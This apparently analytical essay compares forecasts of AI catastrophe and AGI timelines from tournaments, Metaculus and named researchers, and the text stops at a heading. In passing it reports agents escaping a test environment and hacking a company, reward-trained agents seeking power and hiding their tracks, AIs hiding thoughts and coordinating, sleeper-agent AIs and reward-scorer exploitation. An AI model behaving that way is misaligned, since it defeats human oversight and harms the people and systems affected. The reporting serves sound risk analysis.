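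The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for a slow and a rapid scenario, which are compared here with the AI experts' 2022 forecasts. In Wave 9, the institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, much as it had in the 2022 tournament.

| Catastrophe by | AI experts, 2022 | Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress |
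|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The panel experts gave no single overall forecast, but their forecasts for rapid progress suggest an upper limit. An expert who considers rapid progress the most dangerous scenario should have an overall forecast no higher than their forecast for that scenario. If all the experts hold this view, their median overall forecast for 2100 can't be above 10%, which is lower than the 12% from 2022.

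The later group's lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the two groups were made up differently. The tournament figure came from 30 people, while the institute's later panel is much broader and includes economists and policy specialists. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to take AI risk seriously. Still, the later group did not give a higher figure for the century, despite four years of surprising progress.

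The same experts also saw more danger in faster progress. Their forecast for 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Little of this increase can come from AGI being more likely to arrive at all. If AGI had a 70% chance of arriving this century after slow progress to 2030, and was certain to arrive after rapid progress, the slow-scenario forecast should have been 7% rather than 2% if the arrival date made no difference to the danger.

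On the same assumption, the conditional risk is about 3% (2/0.7) when progress is slow and 10% when it is rapid, a ratio of about three and a half. That is close to the steep Metaculus figures discussed earlier and much steeper than Eli Lifland's. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policymakers and society less time to adapt. (The ratio may be somewhat inflated, since the rapid scenario also includes AI that matches the best humans at physical tasks.)

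Even so, ordinary shifts in timelines would barely change the panel's answers. If an expert moved ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, the forecast for 2100 would rise by 0.8 points (0.10 × 8). The panel's 23% and 28% are vote shares, so they can't serve as probabilities for weighting the scenarios into an overall forecast.

Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely than AI killing hundreds of millions of people. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

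### Samotsvety and Metaculus

Hadshar reports that in January 2023 Samotsvety updated its forecast of the chance of AGI to 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its previous forecast did not reach 31% until about 2042.

The update covered only timelines. The members raised their chance of AGI by 2100 from 73% to 81%. If they kept the same estimate of the risk given AGI, their 2022 estimate of a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI would rise to about 28%, or higher if they thought AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner.

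Samotsvety gave an 81% chance of AGI by 2100, close to the 75% from the tournament's superforecasters, but for 2030 Samotsvety gave 31% and the superforecasters 1%. Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover was more than ten times the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe. However, a takeover need not kill anyone, and the two groups also defined AGI differently. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* warned that the forecasts were hard to compare directly, but thought the gap was large enough to show a large disagreement. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and had more technical expertise.

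Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI failure would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 3.99%, and the chance that it would kill more than 95% at 1.9%. Hadshar reports these estimates alongside the tournament's results. Because they come from a single point in time, they can't show whether forecasts rose or fell. They are also hard to reconcile with Metaculus's figures for existential risk given different AGI arrival dates, none of which was below 15%. With an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, those figures imply a risk of at least 12%. Neither set is necessarily wrong, because existential catastrophe is a broader outcome than mass death and the two sets come from different times and different forecasters.

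The table separates the forecasts that people made more than once from those that have no repeat.

| Group | Arrival of advanced AI | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 to early 2023 | Flat (15% growth by 2100: 2.75% to 3%) | Not re-asked in the same form |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 to early 2023 | Fell (same question: 25% to 5%, tiny first sample) | Not re-asked in the same form |
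| Sceptics, 2023 | Single forecast | Flat (0.10% to 0.12%) |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Single forecast | Fell (25% to 20%) |
| Expert panel, 2025 to 2026 | AGI date not re-asked; expected impact rose | Not re-asked |
| Samotsvety, 2022 to 2023 | Rose (AGI by 2100: 73% to 81%) | Not re-asked |
| Metaculus, 2020 to 2026 | AGI date moved from about 2070 to 2033 | Single reading, so no trend |

### Why extinction questions reward accuracy poorly

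More frequent readings from platforms would help only if forecasters had a good reason to give honest answers. Many platforms use a logarithmic score, under which someone who gives an event probability *p* scores ln(p) if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A person who believes the true chance is *q* expects to score

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so honesty pays.

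If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be around to receive a score. A forecaster who cares only about the score can therefore ignore that outcome and maximise ln(1 − *p*), the score if extinction does not happen. This is highest at *p* = 0, so the best strategy is to answer 0% whatever one believes.

Forecasters lose little by answering honestly, which may be why many do. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 3% will score only 0.027 less than one who said 0.38%. That is slightly more than the gain from saying 51% rather than 50% about something that then happens. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters would therefore receive almost the same score, even though their extinction forecasts differed by a factor of eight.

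Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a related problem. Someone who bets on extinction can never collect, so traders can't profit at the end by correcting an extinction probability that is too low. Those who bet on survival have to wait for their payout. If a survival share pays 1 unit in 2100 and money can earn 1% a year elsewhere, a trader in 2026 who is certain that humanity will survive should pay no more than 0.48 units for it (1/1.01⁷⁴). The market could therefore imply a 52% chance of extinction, and that trader would still have no reason to bet against it. Traders can sell before 2100, but then they profit by predicting what other traders will think.

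Questions about disasters short of extinction work better because most forecasters would survive to collect their points if, for example, AI killed 10% of humanity. If the disaster never came, they would still have to wait decades for the answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by asking participants to predict other people's forecasts, which the organisers can check straight away. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at these predictions gave lower risk figures. The median extinction forecast for 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

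The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other forecasters' answers, which is a reason to trust their lower numbers if that skill correlates with skill at predicting the future. But their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other.

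Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for noticing when others have revised their risk estimates, and gives them no direct incentive to revise their own when their timelines shorten. Other people's opinions seem to matter even without a prize. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for both sceptics and worried experts was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

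## Individuals who grew more worried as their timelines shortened

Several well-known researchers have shortened their AI timelines and grown more worried about catastrophe, but few have published two risk estimates for the same outcome and deadline. Joe Carlsmith did, and his estimate roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022. Paul Christiano's near-term estimates from 2026 are far higher than his 2023 statements implied. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became openly alarmed in 2023, but neither had published an earlier probability for comparison. Most of the high estimates from autumn 2026 also lack an earlier figure to compare them with.

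A new estimate with a short deadline can also look like a rise when it isn't one. Someone who comes to expect advanced AI within ten years can assign nearly all of their old long-range probability of catastrophe to the next decade without thinking AI is any more dangerous than before.

The chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years can't be higher than the chance of one ever happening. So if someone's short-range figure is now above their old all-time figure for the same outcome, their overall estimate must have risen. If it is below, their overall estimate might not have changed, and they might only expect the catastrophe sooner.

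### Joe Carlsmith

In April 2021 Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance that AI systems would escape human control and permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070 at about 5% (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith 2021). In May 2022 he added a note raising the figure to more than 10%. Both estimates are for the same outcome and deadline, so the increase reflects a change in his view.

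Carlsmith had reached the 5% by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. The right-hand column below shows one set of changes, not Carlsmith's own, that would take the total past 10%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Illustration for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 80% |
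| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Versions that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still tempting to use | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 70% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 50% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | **10.6%** |

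Only the first premise is about the timeline. The probabilities of the other five multiply to 7.9%, which is Carlsmith's estimate of the risk if such systems are possible by 2070. If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only to 7.9%. He must therefore also have changed his probability for at least one other premise.

That argument has a small gap. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit his premises exactly, and the later figure may include them. Starting from about 7%, certainty about arrival by 2070 would give 11%. But going from 65% to certainty in 13 months would be an extraordinary change of mind. His 65% drew on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022.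 A rise from 65% to 80% seems more consistent with her shift, and by itself it would raise the total only from 5.1% to 6.3%.

An earlier date could also have affected the other premises, since expecting less time gives anyone some reason to raise their probabilities for the third, fourth and fifth. Carlsmith gave the third only 40%, partly because he thought 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. His estimate for the fourth was lower because he expected a good number of warning shots before a trillion-dollar disaster. On the fifth, he thought people had a better chance of containing the damage if AI improved slowly.

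Even so, the shorter timeline probably doesn't explain all of Carlsmith's increase. The Metaculus figures, the steepest discussed earlier, implied that moving the median 15 years earlier would raise conditional risk by about a third. Combining that with an 80% chance of arrival brings Carlsmith's total to about 8%.

The note announcing Carlsmith's increase gives only his new overall probability and doesn't explain which premises he changed or why. He later gave one reason unrelated to timelines. In a May 2023 essay, he wrote that he had come to put less weight on his gut feeling, which was relatively sceptical of the danger.

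His estimates were also unstable by his own account. In 2021 his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. A doubling is therefore not large compared with the usual variation in his estimates, though he did say that his view had changed, not just his mood.

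Timelines continued to shorten considerably after May 2022. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he described the chance of AI destroying humanity's future as double-digit, which is consistent with either a large further increase in his estimate or no further increase.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Soon afterwards he estimated 5 to 20 years, with low confidence.

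He reasoned partly from how digital systems learn. Many copies of one model can each study something different, then pool what they learn by sharing changes to their internal settings, which human brains can't do. This persuaded him that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, rather than a poor imitation of it. That is a reason both to expect superhuman AI sooner and to think it would be harder to control, so his timeline could shorten and his fear grow without one causing the other.

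Hinton's published probabilities all come from after his timelines shortened, so they can't show how far his estimate rose in 2023. In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer reminded him that he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and asked if he had changed his mind. "Not really," he replied, and gave 10% to 20%. Newspapers reported this as an increase in the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, but going from 10% to a range that starts at 10% is a slight rise at most. In September 2026 Axios quoted the same 10% to 20%, though it may have been repeating an old statement.

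His public figure also partly reflects other people's views, so it can stay the same while his own estimate changes. In 2024 he explained that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a lower number because others who understood the subject thought the danger was smaller.

Hinton's estimate covers only the next 30 years, so a shorter timeline can raise it a lot. Hardly any of the danger falls within that period if superhuman AI is 30 to 50 years away, but nearly all of it does if superhuman AI is 5 to 20 years away. Even if Hinton had believed since the 1990s that such AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone, his estimate for the next 30 years would still have jumped from almost nothing to about 15% in 2023.

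Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, shortened his timeline in the same months. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it could be a few years or decades off. That month he also told Australia's ABC he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%.

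The ABC reported two of the inputs to Bengio's 20% estimate. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn those abilities against humanity on a large scale. The estimate therefore depends directly on his timeline. Dividing 20% by 50% gives a risk of about 40% if human-level AI arrives within the decade. Had he kept that conditional risk but given human-level AI only a 5% chance of arriving in that time, as someone might who thought it was probably several decades away, his estimate would have been 2%. This is an illustration, since he published no such figure before 2023, but it shows that a change of timeline alone could have produced most of his 20%.

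In January 2026, Bengio told *Fortune* that his optimism had grown by a big margin over the previous year. He credited research at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He didn't give a new probability of catastrophe, and he hadn't lengthened his timeline. He had become more hopeful that people could make advanced AI safe, and the risk of catastrophe depends on that as well as on when advanced AI arrives.

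### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and heads the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023 he posted separate estimates for outcomes that people often lump together as "doom". The table compares them with his figures from autumn 2026.

| Date | Outcome | Time limit or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
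| April 2023 | Takeover by AI systems that people build | None | 15% |
| April 2023 | The same, or takeover by AI that those systems go on to build | None | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most people die, from any cause | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some way | The same | 46% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
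| September 2026 | The same | 3 years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% |
| November 2026 | Misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | 1 year | About 20% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

Paul Christiano's timeline shortened between 2023 and 2026. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2023, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), when he returned to the podcast three years later, he saw a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

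#### The September statement

When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, Christiano gave the 4% and 15% in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In the main text, he offered two reasons for thinking that the danger was now acute.

The first was about speed. He thought full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. After that, automated researchers could build better ones, and six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

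The second was about the behaviour of AI agents, which developers train by reinforcement learning to earn as much reward as they can. People had long suspected on theoretical grounds that such training might lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks, and Christiano wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the best-known incident, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such evidence raises forecasters' estimates of conditional risk, whatever their timelines.

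His risk estimate for the near future rose several times over. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2030 and a 15% chance of takeover by the systems people build. Multiplied together, these imply a risk of about 2% by 2030. In September 2026 he put the risk at 15% for the period up to September 2029.

It is less clear whether his all-time total rose. The 15% for three years is still below the 22% he had given for takeover at any time, so it could be part of the same 22%. That would leave only 7 points for everything after September 2029. If his conditional risk were still 22%, the September figure would also require about a 68% chance (15/22) that superintelligence arrives early enough for a takeover within three years. This is possible, since Christiano called his forecast extremely uncertain, but it is more likely that his conditional risk had risen somewhat too.

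#### The November figures

Two months later, the estimates looked worse again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and the evaluator METR's finding about the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

He told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which headlines reported as 10%. Taken literally, the remark is consistent with no change from September's 4%, which is also closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio (the midpoint is about 3.2%). In 2023 he had warned that his figures vary from day to day without new evidence, and that he might express the same belief as 33% one day and 66% another.

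Other statements that month make it more likely that his estimate really rose. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto putting the chance of misalignment ending normal life within a year at maybe 20%. That outcome is broader than a takeover because it includes collateral damage, but it would have to be five times as likely as a takeover for September's 4% to still hold. He also told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead at full speed.

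Dividing the 10% by the one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives a rough conditional risk of 30%, compared with 15% or 22% in 2023. The true figure may be higher, because the one-in-three assumes nobody slows down while the 10% allows for some slowing. It may also be lower, if some of the 10% comes from systems short of superintelligence. Either way, Christiano's timeline seems to have changed much more than his view of how dangerous superintelligence would be. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016.

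The even-odds estimate for the fastest possible development is harder to compare with Christiano's 2023 views. He gave no estimate for that case then, and his 22% presumably averaged over careful and careless ways of building AI, so someone could hold both estimates at once.

His new position may have affected his wording, but it probably didn't make him sound more alarmed. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* discussed whether he had softened its tone because he was becoming a director, though one still found it stark compared with his earlier writing. By November he was speaking as a private citizen.

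### The autumn 2026 statements

On 8 September 2026, the day before Christiano's statement, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He complained that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence because it believed itself the only responsible lab. His post drew over 110 million views. His resignation shows that he was worried, but these accounts of the post give no probability, so they don't show that his estimate had risen.

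It did prompt others to give numbers. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, and several more researchers published estimates over the next six weeks.

| Person | Date (2026) | Outcome | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Earlier in the year | AI takeover | 10 years | About 35% |
| Evan Hubinger | September | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Alex Turner | 14 September | AI takeover | None given | About 33% |
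| Neel Nanda | September | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | October | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | None given | About 50% |
| Alex Turner | 23 October | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 33% |

The reports of these statements include an earlier estimate only from Turner, so a rise can't be shown for Hubinger, Nanda, Irving or Shlegeris, however likely it may seem.

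Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his figure in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit that was collecting testimonials from current and former employees of AI companies. People who weren't worried had little reason to take part. A burst of high numbers in one season can mean that more people decided to speak, even if their beliefs hadn't changed in years. Axios makes roughly this point about Hubinger, whose position influential figures in AI had long echoed.

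Some readers suspected that Hubinger's post was meant to advertise how powerful Anthropic's AI was, because it appeared weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. The employees in Palisade's videos said their fears were sincere. An advertising motive would be hard to attribute to Coxon, who was leaving.

#### Hubinger and Nanda

Hubinger's reason was that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That is a claim about conditional risk, and it would have been just as true in 2020, when nobody had a plan either, but people might now need one sooner. Someone with a fairly moderate and unchanged view of the danger could reach a figure like his just by shortening their timeline. For example, a person who gave extinction a 12% chance if superintelligence arrived, and who raised the chance of its arriving within ten years from 20% to 90%,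 would go from 2.4% to 10.8% on Hubinger's question.

Nanda called his 10% "ridiculously high", meaning that no one should accept such odds. The estimate has no time limit, so a shorter timeline should barely affect it. It is also no higher than the median AI safety researchers gave in the August 2020 survey, although the survey question covered other catastrophes as well as extinction.

#### Geoffrey Irving

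Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. He told Reuters in September that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast", the closest any of these researchers came to describing a trend. A few days later he published an essay in *TIME*. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he put the chance that superintelligent AI kills all humans at roughly 50%.

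Irving's reasons in the essay don't depend much on when advanced AI arrives. He thought an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AIs. Companies already train for abilities very close to these. He didn't claim the 50% was precise, and used it to argue that researchers still disagree about the most basic questions in AI safety and won't settle them until it is too late to change course.

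Irving's 50% estimate rests on unresolved disagreement, so it can stay the same for years. The natural reading is that he meant the risk once people build superintelligence. If so, "ramping up" may describe the approach of superintelligence more than any change in the 50%. Timing matters to his argument only because a longer wait might let researchers settle some of those disagreements before superintelligence arrives.

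#### Alex Turner

Turner, who had recently left Google DeepMind, is the only person in the group with two estimates, made only 39 days apart. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports both. In *The Guardian* in September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, with no time limit in that passage. At a summit in New Delhi in October, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three.

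The probability is the same, but the second outcome is much narrower because it requires AI to kill humanity within ten years, not just take over at some point. Both figures can reflect the same view only if Turner expects nearly every takeover to happen within the decade and kill everyone. Otherwise, his estimate rose in under six weeks or, more plausibly, he used one rough number for the whole danger and varied the wording. He called the October estimate an intuitive judgement from experience, not the output of a model.

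Over a longer period he does seem to have become more worried. In his March 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he criticised several standard reasons for expecting AI to turn on people. He gave no comparable probability in the post, so the size of the change is unknown. In New Delhi he worried that researchers may not be able to anticipate what emerges from the largest training runs. He wanted the leading companies to slow those runs to give safety work more time, which suggests he thinks the risk depends on speed.

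#### Buck Shlegeris

Shlegeris and Hubinger may agree about the risk of extinction, even though Shlegeris's figure is 35% and Hubinger's is 10%. Shlegeris's 35% is for an AI takeover in the next decade. He largely accepted his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that, if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance that humans die out within the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of about 9% (0.35 × 0.25) from a takeover in the next decade, though some of those extinctions would come long after Hubinger's deadline.

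Greenblatt also expected about half of the people alive to die, on average, after a takeover. On that view, a takeover would be an unprecedented disaster but would usually leave survivors. Anyone who shares this view could not give Turner's October answer, because if a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, a 33% chance of extinction would require a 132% chance of takeover (0.33/0.25).

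## Individuals whose estimates fell or held steady

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70% in both 2024 and 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, lowered his estimate from about 33% in 2023 to 20% in 2026. Alexander's timeline hardly moved over that period, and Kokotajlo's was a little longer in 2026 than in 2024, so these figures are not evidence that people can come to expect AGI sooner without growing more worried.

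Most of the best-known cases have a similar weakness, partly because few people published estimates early enough. According to Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article, the term became prominent in 2023, after GPT-4's release. By then, many people who followed AI closely had already shortened their timelines.

### Reassuring news in 2023

Several people lowered their estimates in 2023 because the world was reacting to AI better than they had expected. One was Kokotajlo, then a forecaster at OpenAI. In a comment that year, he noted that Hinton and Bengio had become publicly worried, and that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had been received better than he expected. He added that the leading companies, especially OpenAI, kept saying that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. He also mentioned technical progress, including experiments in which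 researchers changed a neural network's behaviour by adding to its internal activations.

He had feared that companies would insist AI was safe and that governments would believe them until it was too late. He now thought this was less likely, and that regulation was more likely to give safety researchers extra years to work. He still thought the most likely outcome was a bad one, in which governments regulated AI too weakly to delay the dangerous systems by much.

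His timeline did not change during this period, so the good news was only about the risk once AGI arrived. The AI Futures Project, which he later founded, lists his median date for AGI as 2027 in both December 2022 and November 2023. He wrote that the rush of companies into AI was "already priced in", since it matched a scenario he had written in 2021, in which AI took over in 2027.

A reader who replied to Kokotajlo agreed that things were going better than expected but had become more pessimistic. Much of the reader's hope had rested on two especially good futures that now seemed less likely: AI progress stalling before human level, or people handling the danger very competently. Kokotajlo answered that he had basically ruled out those futures by 2021.

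The same news can reasonably raise one person's estimate and lower another's. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, and a 50% risk of catastrophe if it doesn't. Their total estimate is 30% (0.6 × 0.5). If the chance of a stall falls to 10% and good news about governance lowers the risk without a stall to 45%, their total rises to 40.5% (0.9 × 0.45). Someone who never expected a stall would go from 50% to 45%.

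People discussing *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?* gave similar reasons for lower estimates. One went from about 30% to about 25% because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, which this person had not predicted. Their timelines had not changed, since little about GPT-4's abilities had surprised them.

Another participant said their probability of catastrophe had fallen because AI risk had become a respectable subject, but only moderately, "because timelines are looking shorter as well". This is unusually direct evidence that someone connects their timelines with their estimate of risk. Their overall estimate alone might have suggested no connection, because it fell as AGI seemed to draw nearer.

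ChatGPT had also made this participant more hopeful about using people's ratings of an AI's answers to train it to behave well in ordinary situations. The participant later lost some of that hope, quoting a former DeepMind employee who had found that larger models were better at exploiting flaws in the system that scores their answers, so researchers had to keep collecting new ratings. A chatbot that seemed easy to steer might therefore have taken a lot of work that users never saw.

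A third forum user moved towards the superforecasters' low estimates during 2023. This user expected early AI failures to cause visible harm and provoke a reaction, as the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had on a small scale, and thought politicians and the public had understood the danger faster than AI safety researchers had assumed they would. The user also doubted that adding computing power would keep producing progress at the same rate. Someone with that doubt may well have been lengthening their timeline, so this fall doesn't count against a link between shorter timelines and higher estimates either.

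Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, is a better example of someone whose timeline shortened. In March 2023 he conceded a bet against rapid AI progress well before it was due to end, because he expected to lose. That October he argued that GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people. He thought this should make people more optimistic about alignment, because a long-standing worry was that nobody could specify human values precisely enough for a machine to follow.

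Researchers at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. If they are right, GPT-4's moral judgement is weak evidence about conditional risk. Barnett also gave no probability, so his argument shows how his thinking about alignment shifted but not whether his overall estimate fell as his timeline shortened.

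### Scott Alexander

Alexander published his 33% estimate in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* on Astral Codex Ten in March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. His later post there, *My AI Opinions*, gives dates and probabilities for several steps.

| | March 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI at or near human level | As capable as a human genius in the 2030s | Able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034 (median) |
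| AI that people could no longer stop | 2040s | About 10 years after the first milestone (median) |
| Catastrophe | About 33% | 20% |

His timeline was almost the same in both essays. Adding the two 2026 medians, which is only a rough method, puts the point of no return, when people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, in the mid-2040s. The sequence of events he considered most likely puts it slightly earlier, around the late 2030s or early 2040s. In 2023 he had told readers to imagine "world-killers" in the 2040s. He worked on AI 2027 but gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as they do in its scenario.

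The central argument for optimism did not change much either. In 2023 Alexander expected many generations of AI between the systems of that time and one clever enough to invent weapons that could kill everyone. He expected those intermediate systems to be at least partly cooperative. If millions of them, each as clever as Einstein, worked on alignment for what felt to them like centuries, they might solve it in time. He also gave the pessimistic reply that some of them might be sleeper agents, which would hand over convincing solutions that didn't work.

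By 2026 he had evidence from several more generations of AI, and language models seemed to him surprisingly friendly and not inclined to plot. He also drew hope from research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. That is alarming, but it suggests that models learn a single broad distinction between what humans consider good and evil, so training a model to be good in some situations might make it good in others.

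He also credited the companies' safety work. If they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he saw a 50% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity. Given their actual efforts, he put the chance at 20%. He offered these reasons for choosing 20% but didn't present them as why he had lowered his estimate from 33%, so how much each one contributed to the fall is a guess.

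The two estimates also cover a fairly narrow outcome. In 2023 Alexander was discussing whether "we die". In 2026 he added that, if the first AIs past the point of no return didn't eliminate humanity, there was still a 30% chance that something else would permanently limit its potential, such as a tyranny with AI at its command or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. His probability for the broader disaster is therefore

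0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44, or 44%.

Alexander's estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 33% to 20%. He gave no 2023 figure to compare with his 44% estimate that AI would ruin the future in some way, so that broader estimate may not have fallen.

He thought the risk would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. But he didn't think delay was worth much in itself. He gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger, that chance should have lowered his estimate from 20% to 12% (0.6 × 20%). He kept it at 20%, partly because he thought a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and partly because he expected pauses in scenarios that were already safer.

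He said that he had rounded to 20%, and that his real figure might be a few points lower once he allowed for a pause. He also wondered whether he had become too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland are especially useful cases because their timelines moved in both directions. If shorter timelines raise someone's estimate of the risk, longer ones should lower it. Both men gave later dates at the end of 2025 than at the start. Their change was part of a wider swing that, according to Wiblin (2026), left many forecasts later than they had been before the first reasoning models.

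The table gives each man's median date for AGI, which AI Futures Project compiled from old posts, comments and surveys. The April 2026 entries account for the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported for both men.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
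| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's early entries are rough. He gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 in 2018 and a 40% chance in early 2020, and the dates listed for those entries are guesses at the medians these probabilities imply. The November 2020 entry is his date for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

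News coverage made the later shift look much bigger than it was. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End* (2026) compared a prediction of 2027 with a new date of about 2034 for superintelligence. AI Futures Project objected to similar comparisons in other outlets, because 2027 had been the most likely year and the new date came from running a model with Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median moved by less than three years between the publication of AI 2027 and January 2026.

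#### Kokotajlo's 70%

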